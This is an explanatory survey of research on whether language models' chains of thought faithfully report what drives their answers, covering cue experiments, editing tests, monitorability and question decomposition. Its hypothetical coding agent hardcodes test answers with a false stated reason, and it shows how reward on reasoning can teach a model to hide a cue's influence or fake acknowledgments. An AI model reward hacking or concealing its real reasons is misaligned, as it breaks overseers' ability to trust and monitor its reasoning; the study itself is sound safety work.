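# Training for faithful chain-of-thought reasoning and its tension with process supervision

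## Chains of thought and what it means for one to be faithful

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives a final answer or takes an action. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" that lead to the answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm will typically write that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three lengths to get 30 cm. Early models wrote such chains only when the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Prompting for these steps was useful because a model that writes them can use more computation on a problem that needs it.

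The steps also look like an explanation, and many people use them as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7% rest a central claim on the chain being a true account of the model's internal computation. The figure is rough because GPT-4o did the sorting from excerpts. But nothing in the way a model produces these steps guarantees that they describe how it got its answer.

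### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a chain without any special prompt because their developers trained them to do so with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the model's weights are updated to make the high-scoring text more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 outputs for each training question, each containing some reasoning followed by an answer. A program checked the answer against the known solution or, for code, ran it against a set of tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the required markers, so no part of the reward depended on the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an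 American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach.

Each output's reward $r_i$ counts only in comparison with the other outputs for the same question. DeepSeek's algorithm computes an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right output gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. (The full objective also limits the size of each change and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.) A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time, so the log-probability of a whole output $o_i$ to a question $q$ is a sum over its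 tokens:

$$\log \pi(o_i \mid q) = \sum_t \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

To a first approximation, the same $A_i$ multiplies every term in that sum, so training gives equal weight to the decisive line of algebra, the false start before it and the filler around both.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers this a serious defect, because a model that tries several wrong approaches before reaching the right answer learns to do more of everything it did along the way, including the wrong approaches. He was talking about wasted learning, but the same mechanism matters for truthfulness, because the update strengthens the text that came before a rewarded answer, whether or not that text helped produce it.

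OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), however, argues that training of this kind in effect searches for the chains that most help a model reach a high-reward answer, and that the model has no reason to disguise anything in its chain if the reward doesn't depend on what the chain contains. That seems right for a hard calculation, where the model has to write down its working. The argument is weaker for influences that need no working, such as an answer in the prompt that the model can copy without mentioning it.

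Developers also sometimes reward the chain of thought directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, with an added reward for the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek also applied a safety reward to both the reasoning and the answer, but applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary.

### Faithful, plausible, correct, monitorable

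Suppose a model is given a multiple-choice question about whether Earth, Jupiter or Mars has the shortest day, and it correctly picks Jupiter. When a line is added to the prompt saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Mars, the model switches to Mars. The added line is a cue, which is material added to a prompt to sway the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses cues of this kind. In its chain of thought, the model might write that Mars is small and light and so needs less time to turn once, or it might write that Jupiter looked right but the professor probably knows better. Both chains end in the same wrong answer, but only the second mentions the professor's opinion, which caused the switch.

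Suppose a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs, is asked to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and it can read the three tests the function must pass. It could write the general calculation, or it could hardcode the answers by writing three lines that recognise the pairs of dates in the tests and return the expected numbers. Both versions pass the tests and earn the same reward, but the hardcoded one is useless for any other pair of dates. Hardcoding is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

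Reasoning is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the answer, and *plausible* if it looks sound to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) drew this distinction for language systems in general, using the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who believes the explanation attached to the prediction. A convincing explanation that misstates how the program made its prediction may be the worst kind to give that judge. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train language models in ways that favour plausibility, and that most evaluations of models' explanations also assess plausibility.

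*Correct* reasoning has valid steps and a right answer, judged against the problem rather than the model. In a definition that *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, Camburu warns against confusing correctness with faithfulness, since an explanation can be a good argument for an answer without being how the model arrived at it. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the reasoning can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating. It depends on the reader as well as the text, as OpenAI points out, so a better monitor can raise it with no change to the model.

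Barez and colleagues give three main criteria for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps should matter to the conclusion, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor. The chain should also disclose every critical cause, though it need not record every internal computation, which would be infeasible. They add soundness as a fourth criterion but concede that it is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately.

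The four properties come apart easily:

- **Correct and plausible, but unfaithful.** Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, features that act like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") worked alongside features that calculate. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying.
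- **Faithful, but incorrect.** The chain that defers to the professor is an accurate report of a bad decision. Hase and Potts take the same view: their aim is for the chain to show whether the model relied on the cue, and whether it should have is a separate matter.
- **A correct answer from implausible steps.** In the triangle problem, a model might work out the hypotenuse as 16 cm, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" and finish with the right perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would have got a different total, so the correction happened somewhere outside the text.
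- **Monitorable, but not faithful.** The coding agent writes that it will return the three expected values directly because this keeps the program fast. A monitor catches the hardcoding at once. If speed had nothing to do with it, the stated reason is still false.

The coding case shows why successful monitoring is poor evidence of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes one link from the model's internal computation to the text and another from the text to the monitor's verdict. Faithfulness concerns the first link and monitorability the second, so a monitor can perform well even when no one has verified that the text reflects the computation. A chain could also record the computation accurately in a shorthand that no monitor can read.

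### The demonstration by Turpin and colleagues

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made the gap between plausible and faithful reasoning widely known. They took questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and compared a model's answers with and without a cue in the prompt. The models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date and wrote chains of thought only when prompted, but later work still follows this experimental design.

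One cue was a pattern in the prompt's opening examples. In the cued version, the right answer to each of these several worked examples was (A). Another cue was a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer. For both cues, the team kept only the questions where the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so that any influence it had would lower accuracy. They also looked at social stereotypes and found that models justified answers biased against particular demographic groups without mentioning the bias.

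Barez and colleagues report that accuracy across the suite of tasks fell by as much as 36% when the cues favoured wrong answers. For the always-(A) pattern, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, report a drop of only 4.7 percentage points for Claude 1.0. However much accuracy fell, the chains argued in detail for the cued answer and almost never mentioned the cue.

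The two versions of a prompt differ only in the cue, so the cue must have caused any systematic shift in the answers, and a chain that doesn't mention it omits a cause. The written reasoning may still have influenced the answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 is asked how an oil spill affects plants. Without a cue, the chain says that spills reduce the available nutrients. With a cue towards another option, it says that oil breaks down and leaves the plants with more nutrients on balance. Each chain supports the answer that follows it, so the cue may well have changed the answer by changing which arguments the model wrote down. In that case, the chain did lead to the answer but left out the cue's influence, which a closer reading of that chain alone would not reveal.

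Other teams got similar results. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave an Anthropic model 1,200 questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 21.3 points when the model wrote a chain of thought and by 16.6 points when it answered immediately after seeing worked examples, so writing out the reasoning did not protect the model. They never saw a chain mention the suggestion. The always-(A) pattern lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but they warn against comparing that figure with Turpin's because the tasks and prompts differed. Chua and colleagues read by hand 1,040 answers that followed a cue, from GPT-3.5 and versions of it that they had trained further. For most of their nine cues, they found no answer that mentioned the cue. In the original GPT-3.5, the highest rate of mention for any cue was 4%.

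Newer reasoning models mention cues more often, though the rate varies widely between models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Researchers disagree about how well such counts measure faithfulness, and some think they make models look less faithful than they are.

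### Rewards on results and rewards on steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer matches the key or the program passes its tests. It is easy to automate, but it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes this weakness in final-answer checking.

In process supervision, people or a scoring model give feedback on each step of the reasoning. This can penalize a bad step even when the final answer is correct, but it requires a judge that can assess partial solutions. Karpathy told Patel that a model trained for long against a language-model judge will almost certainly find ways to cheat it.

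*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) points out that training is not process-based just because the model writes out its reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote thousands of words per problem, but its feedback was based on the answer.

A developer wants reasoning that is sound at each step and truthful about its causes. An ordinary reward, whether for results or for steps, is computed from the prompt and the text, while faithfulness is a relation between the text and the computation behind it. Two runs can therefore contain the same chain word for word and earn the same reward, yet differ in faithfulness. If a grader, the program or model whose score becomes part of the reward, marks down any chain that cites the professor as a reason, training will make sentences about the professor rarer. The model can achieve this by ignoring the professor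 or by following her without saying so, and the grader scores both the same. The coding agent is a harder case because the tests still reward hardcoded answers. If every chain that mentions the hardcoding is penalised, a hardcoded function whose chain doesn't mention it earns as much as a real solution. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs information that the chain does not contain, such as how the model answers when the professor's line is removed from the prompt.

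## Choosing a measure of faithfulness before training

A developer can measure faithfulness by changing the prompt or the chain of thought and running the model again. Editing the chain shows whether the answer depends on it. Editing the prompt shows what in the prompt drives the answer, and the developer can then check whether the chain mentions it. A reader who sees the chain can also try to predict how the model will answer a changed question. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the developer needs to choose a test and record the model's score on it before training starts.

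### Editing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the editing tests that later work builds on. They ran a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, where its chains averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they asked the model for an answer with no chain, then with only the first sentence, then with the first two, and so on. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the remaining sentences probably had no effect on it. The team calls such reasoning post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after the conclusion was settled.

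Each task's score is the area above a curve showing how often the model gave the same answer with a truncated chain of thought as with the full one. A score of 0 means truncation never changed the answer. Algebra word problems (the AQuA benchmark) scored 0.44, and easy school science questions (ARC Easy) scored 0.02.

In a second test, another language model rewrote one sentence of the chain to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The altered chain changed the second figure to 20%, so the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Although 6% was not among the options, the model chose 4.67% rather than going back to find the error. Algebra again scored highest and easy science lowest.

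The team also replaced the chain with a string of dots to test whether the extra computation alone would improve accuracy, and it did not. Paraphrasing the chain left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. These results come from one 2023 model, so a developer would have to repeat the tests on a current one.

The accuracy gained by writing a chain of thought is a poor substitute for a measure of faithfulness. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing a chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet the truncation score was the second highest of the eight tasks.

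How much a model's answers seem to depend on its chain of thought varies greatly with how the chain is edited. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, using questions that the models had answered correctly. When they replaced the chain with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they substituted a chain that argued for the wrong answer, more than half the answers changed for every model on one task, spotting anachronisms. The original chain had added little or nothing to most models' accuracy on that task, so these models followed misleading reasoning even where they didn't need reasoning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that cutting off the end of the chain disrupted answers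 less than inserting a wrong value, which models often copied straight into the answer.

Cox and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activations from just before the chain began. It predicted the eventual answer well on most tasks, with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It did worst on logical deduction, where most of the models gained a lot from writing out their reasoning. This supports removal as the better test of whether the model's answer was already set before the chain began, while substitution tests whether text in the chain can override that answer.

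When the question is easy, both tests lower a model's faithfulness score for good behavior, such as noticing a planted mistake and answering correctly anyway. A high score doesn't establish faithfulness either, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge. If the professor's opinion sways the answer through an argument about Mars's small size, a chain that never mentions her can still score high on every editing test.

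### Model size and reliance on the written steps

Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models relied less on their chains of thought on most of the tasks they studied. If that trend held everywhere, written reasoning would become less informative as models improved. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham et al., 2024) cast doubt on this trend. According to *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026), Bentham and colleagues repeated the test on three model families and corrected for each model's bias towards particular answer options. Small models then looked far less unfaithful, and the corrected score tracked accuracy closely ($R^2 = 0.74$), so the score may partly measure ability.

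Xin's own experiment found the opposite trend on a task where every correct intermediate step is known. Four letters sit in four boxes, the prompt lists a series of swaps, and the model writes out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but legal one and let the model continue. If the later steps and the answer all followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on the written chain. In the Qwen3 family, they did so in 16–18% of cases for the models with 0.6 billion parameters and 97–100% for those with 14 billion. The rate also rose with size in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

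A small model might fail to follow the edit because it can't keep track of the boxes. This is a serious worry because reliance and step accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 across all 25 models. Xin repeated the analysis using only problems where the model's own steps were correct before the edit. The rate for the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model rose from 18% to 44%, which is still far below the 14-billion-parameter model's. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance increased with size (a rank correlation of 0.80).

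The two findings are compatible if reliance depends on how hard the task is for the model. Without a chain, none of those 12 models did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps. They had to write the steps down, and the larger ones used them more consistently. On two-swap problems, the accuracy of post-trained Qwen3 models without a chain rose with model size from 9% to 58%, and Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually as models solve such problems internally. Many of the questions Lanham and colleagues used were easy for their main model, which got 96% on ARC Easy without a chain. They also found that models relied less on the chain in easier versions of an addition task.

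Xin's evidence is narrow: it comes from one synthetic task and one type of edit, with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode switched off. The largest models were already close to 100%, so the experiment couldn't show whether reliance falls again in more capable ones. But it does show why the developer should also measure accuracy without the chain when using editing tests. Training that makes a task easier for the model can lower its reliance on the chain without making its reasoning less truthful.

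### Checking whether the chain mentions a cue

A developer has to edit the prompt to find out what a chain of thought leaves out. Like Turpin's team, Young compares the model's answers with and without a hint. Young's hint points to a randomly chosen wrong answer and counts as influential only if the model switches to that answer, which happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint.

The six kinds of hint come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025). Young reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had swayed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors, so we can't tell from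 the two figures whether DeepSeek-R1 usually acknowledges the hints that sway it.

The definition of faithfulness alone can change the result considerably. Young scored the same chains twice, once with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and once with a pipeline that searched for certain phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models. The judge found acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7% of cases and the pipeline in 82.6%. For hints that cite a professor's opinion, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The results probably differed because the pipeline accepted a phrase such as "the professor believes" as enough, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer.

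The published rates rank the models differently under the two methods, although Young says that the ranking stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of twelve according to the judge and first according to the pipeline, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. A developer should choose the definition, the judge and its prompt before training and keep them the same afterwards.

The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on the mix of hints. The judge found acknowledgment in 35.5% of cases where the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer before, compared with 79.4% where the hint came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The developer must also decide which text to search. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. If a test mixes the two, the developer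 can't tell a change in the reasoning from a change in how the model writes its answers.

An acknowledgment rate also misses false acknowledgments, because it covers only the cases where the cue changed the answer. A model that said in every chain of thought that the professor had influenced its answer, even when she hadn't, would score 100%.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulation detects false claims of influence as well as omissions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes a test in which a person reads a question and the model's answer and explanation, then either predicts how the model would answer a different question or says that the explanation gives no basis for a prediction. An explanation is precise if these predictions match the model's actual answers, and general if it supports predictions about a wide range of other questions.

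A reader may predict a model's behavior well without learning anything from its explanation, for example by knowing the subject. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) deals with this by asking human users and model judges to predict both before and after they see the explanation. Hase and Potts use two language models as simulators, one that sees the chain and one that sees only the question and the model's answer. The chain helped if only the first simulator predicts correctly, and it was misleading if only the second does.

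In their cue experiments, the model answers a question that contains a cue, and the simulator predicts its answer to the same question without the cue. Each question has only two options, so if removing the cue changes the answer, the change must be towards the cue or away from it. They also have a language model write more varied counterfactuals, for example by swapping the things a question is about or changing "most" to "least". They keep the ones where the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer, because a simulator that relies on its own knowledge will mispredict the model's answers to those.

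The cue version amounts to a monitoring test, since the simulator is in effect deciding whether the cue changed the answer. Accuracy is a bad score for such a test when most cues fail. Hase and Potts use the G-mean, which combines recall (the true positive rate, TPR) with the false positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

The cues reserved for testing change 16% of gpt-oss-120b's answers on average. At that rate, cues would sway 160 of 1,000 answers. A monitor with 40% recall and a 10% false positive rate would catch 64 of the swayed answers and miss 96. It would wrongly flag 84 of the other 840 answers and clear 756. Its accuracy would be 82% and its G-mean would be $\sqrt{0.40 \times 0.90} = 0.60$. A monitor that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy of 84%, because it would be right about all 840 unswayed answers, but its recall would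 be zero and so would its G-mean. A monitor that flags everything would also have a G-mean of zero.

Another advantage of the G-mean is that it does not depend on how strong the cues are. The cues used in training sway 35% of answers. At that rate, with the same recall and false positive rate, the first monitor's accuracy would drop to 72.5%, but its G-mean would stay at 0.60.

A G-mean of 0.60 is only 0.10 higher than a monitor would get by flagging half of all answers at random, which gives a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 50%. The G-mean also doesn't measure the share of flags that are correct, which matters to a team that has to investigate each one. In the example, only 64 of the 148 flags (43%) are correct.

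### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

All of these tests need a specially designed probe, such as a cue or a set of altered questions. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that work on any task. They treat a response as a prompt $P$, a chain $C$ and an answer $A$, and call the reasoning faithful if the information that determines the answer travels from $P$ to $C$ to $A$ without a direct shortcut from $P$ to $A$. They break this down into three properties:

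- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if the chain leaves only one possible answer and 1 bit if it leaves two equally likely ones.
- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. $I$ is conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing $P$ reduces the remaining uncertainty about $A$.
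- **Necessity:** $A$ depends causally on $C$, so changing the chain changes the answer. Transcripts alone can't establish this, because someone has to make the change and observe the result.

Jia and colleagues call sufficiency, necessity and completeness logically independent. A chain can be sufficient without being necessary if it leads to Jupiter but the model had already picked Jupiter and would have given the same answer after any other chain. It can be complete without being sufficient if the model ends up guessing at random, because neither the chain nor the prompt then predicts the answer, so the prompt adds nothing. It can be necessary without being complete if the written steps affect the answer but a hint in the prompt also affects it directly.

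The independence has one exception. By definition,

$$I(P;A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \le H(A \mid C)$$

so a chain that leaves no uncertainty about the answer is automatically complete. In practice the two can still come apart, because Jia and colleagues measure them with different models.

They measure sufficiency by giving the chain to an outside reference model and computing the entropy of its predicted answer. For the other two, they block parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens. KL-DE is the change in the model's answer probabilities when the answer can no longer draw directly on the prompt, and KL-Nec is the change when it can't draw on the chain:

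$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. A low KL-DE should indicate completeness, and a high KL-Nec should indicate necessity. Their alternative uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token's internal representation. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity (lower is better), and Grad-Nec is the chain's share (higher is better).

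They checked these measures on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with hints added. They kept only the examples where the hint changed the model's answer, and four language models judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%. The entropy measure and both gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the two models in the wrong order, because removing the chain changed Qwen3-8B's answers less.

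One plausible reason is that a chain that openly follows a hint repeats information still in the prompt, so the model can reread the hint and give the same answer without the chain. KL-DE has a different weakness. When the model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are late in training, the score varies erratically with the small amount of uncertainty left. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures.

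The validation only weakly supports that choice. The differences are statistically significant across examples, but only two models are ranked, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The validation also uses acknowledgment of hints as its standard of comparison, which has the problems of definition that Young's results reveal. Jia and colleagues describe their measures as diagnostics, not as definitive tests of the model's internal computation.

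The information-flow measures detect influences that bypass the chain, but they can miss a cue that shapes the chain from the start, as may have happened in the oil-spill example. A chain shaped this way can be sufficient, complete and necessary without mentioning the cue.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, apply a similar idea within the chain. For each step, they identify the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows, given the problem. They then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step depends on this set and how much it depends on the rest of the preceding reasoning. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the second amount as a share of the total. It can locate the step where the model's behaviour diverges from the stated logic, but it takes a lot of computation and requires correctly identifying which steps support which.

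### Matching the measure to the purpose

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer depend on the written steps? | Remove or edit the chain, on tasks the model can't do without one | Misses causes that the chain omits |
| Does the chain disclose a known influence? | Add cues, and count false claims of influence as well as omissions | Covers only the cues tried, and varies with the judge |
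| Does the chain tell a reader how the model will behave? | Counterfactual simulation, compared with a reader who can't see the chain | Depends on the reader |
| Is training opening a shortcut around the chain? | Entropy and gradient measures | Little validation, and gradients require access to the weights |

A developer who only wants to catch one kind of misbehaviour, such as hardcoded tests, can measure monitorability for that behaviour directly. Claiming that a model's reasoning is faithful requires at least an editing test and a cue test, because a chain of thought can pass either one and fail the other.

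Once a measure becomes part of the training reward, a higher score on it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since the model may have learned to raise the score without becoming more faithful. If the reward is the rate at which chains acknowledge cues, the model can state in every chain that the cue determined its answer. Its acknowledgment rate would then be 100%, but a monitor that relied on those statements would have a false positive rate of 100% and a G-mean of 0. If the reward is for answers that change when the chain is edited, the model can learn to follow planted errors that it used to correct.

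Before training begins, the developer therefore has to set aside a check that differs from the target. Hase and Potts train on six cues and test on six others. Even that check can be too similar to the target, since their improvements didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one. Jia and colleagues, who change how the model learns from the reward but not the reward itself, trained one model on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only when they tested it. The safest held-out check is a different type of test with a different judge. For instance, a model trained to mention cues would also have to pass an editing test and help a simulator that wasn't used in its training.

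## Splitting a question into parts answered separately

When a model writes an ordinary chain of thought, it has access to the whole prompt, so a cue in the prompt can influence every step. Question decomposition has the model break the question into simpler subquestions and answer those first. In its strictest form, fresh copies of the model answer the subquestions without access to the original prompt or the cue in it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this in 2023 using prompts, with no extra training.

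### One question, three methods

One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is yes. Suppose the user adds that they think the answer is no.

With ordinary chain of thought, the suggestion can affect the facts the model writes down. For example, the model might date The Shins to 2006.

Chain-of-thought decomposition changes only the format. The model writes a subquestion (when did The Shins form?), answers it, does the same for Paramore and then chooses an option. All of this happens in one context, so the model still sees the suggestion when it answers each subquestion and can still give the wrong date.

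Factored decomposition moves the subquestions into separate contexts:

1. The model sees the full question and lists subquestions. Some have gaps to fill in later. To find the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's top scorer, for instance, the model first has to learn who the scorer is.
2. A fresh copy of the model receives one subquestion, with some general instructions and examples, and returns an answer. The model that wrote the list fills in the gaps, revises what remains and sends out more subquestions until it has what it needs.
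3. The model sees the original question again, now with the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

The copy that supplies the date 1996 in step 2 is not given the suggestion, so the suggestion has no effect if the subquestions are sensible and the model follows the answers in step 3.

### What the 2023 experiment found

The team used one model, an Anthropic assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions usually require combining several facts. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions. The prompts for all the methods below included the same 14 example questions. The first column is a baseline in which the model answers without writing any reasoning.

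| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy when every example's answer is (A) (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

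Factored decomposition's answers depended most on the written reasoning, as measured by the truncation and corruption scores, and the user's wrong suggestion hurt this method least. The always-(A) pattern barely affected the two decomposition methods, and the team attributes the 2.1-point gain to noise.

The middle method, chain-of-thought decomposition, helps separate the effect of the format from the effect of isolation. Writing the reasoning as questions and answers raised the corruption score from 9.6% to 28.7%, which was most of the total rise. But it also made the model easier to sway, and accuracy dropped 29.1 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. Only using separate contexts reduced that drop. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rate chain-of-thought decomposition as more faithful overall than ordinary chain of thought, but their rating averages the normalized scores, which hides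 that the scores moved in opposite directions.

Part of factored decomposition's advantage on the truncation and corruption tests may come from its instructions. The prompt for the last step tells the model that the subanswers were selected for their accuracy and that it should defer to them. The other two methods' prompts have no such line. A model told to defer will follow a planted error more often. The instruction can't explain the jump in the corruption score for chain-of-thought decomposition, but it could explain some of the further rise for factored decomposition.

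The team declined to count one result in the method's favour. In a separate test, users described their own views before asking a related question. With factored decomposition, the model disagreed with the user 14.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% for ordinary chain of thought. (A model unaffected by the user's views would disagree 50% of the time.) But in the ordinary chains of thought, the model openly discussed what the user would want to hear, so it was not hiding the influence. Factored decomposition probably did better only because the model left the user's views out of its subquestions.

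### The cost in accuracy

The most faithful method by these tests was also the least accurate of the three, scoring 4.2 points below ordinary chain of thought. It beat the baseline without reasoning by 2.1 points on average, but the results varied by dataset. It gained 6 points on HotpotQA and 4 on StrategyQA, where questions divide naturally into parts, but only 0.6 on TruthfulQA, and it scored 2.3 points below the baseline on OpenBookQA.

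Some of the loss came from badly written subquestions. The model was instructed never to write something like "the teacher" without explaining who the teacher is, because whoever answers the subquestion can't see the original problem. The model sometimes left out the explanation anyway, got no useful answer and asked the same question again.

Answering the parts in isolation lowers accuracy when the prompt isn't misleading but raises it when the prompt is. Subtracting the drops in the table gives an accuracy of about 73% for factored decomposition when the user suggests a wrong answer, compared with about 65% for ordinary chain of thought.

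These results come from a single model that is long out of date. In a post about the work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, the team calls the lost accuracy an "alignment tax" but has very low confidence that the finding generalizes. They expect training a model to answer by decomposition could reduce or eliminate this loss.

### How a cue can still get through

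The remaining 9.2-point drop shows that the user's suggestion still influenced some answers. It can affect the choice of subquestions, because the model that writes them has seen it. That model could ask when The Shins became famous instead of when they formed, and get a true answer that favours the wrong option. It could also copy the suggestion into a subquestion, by asking whether a Stanford professor is right that Mars has the shortest day. A reader would easily spot the copied suggestion, but a slanted choice of subquestions is harder to recognise because each one looks reasonable.

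The other route is the final step, where the model can disregard the subanswers. In one published sample, the question is when to watch out for vampires. According to the subanswers, vampires don't exist, folklore has them active at night, and the time to watch for them is during a new moon. The options included "at night" and "vampires aren't real", but the model chose "in dark places", which nothing in the written reasoning explains.

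Christian and Mazor tested isolation more recently in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and compared each decision with the one the model made when the description left out race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the two differed by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. When they put a redacted description into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that, the difference grew to 7.25. The model could not disregard what was still in its context, which fits the poor result for chain-of-thought decomposition in 2023.

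When the model instead received the answer of a fresh copy that had seen only the redacted description, the difference fell below its original level. This result is nearly automatic, since the model only has to repeat the copy's answer. Getting the model to write the redacted prompt itself is harder. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases, and a third of those requests still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's requests. Some requests also left out the question, as if the copy could see the conversation.

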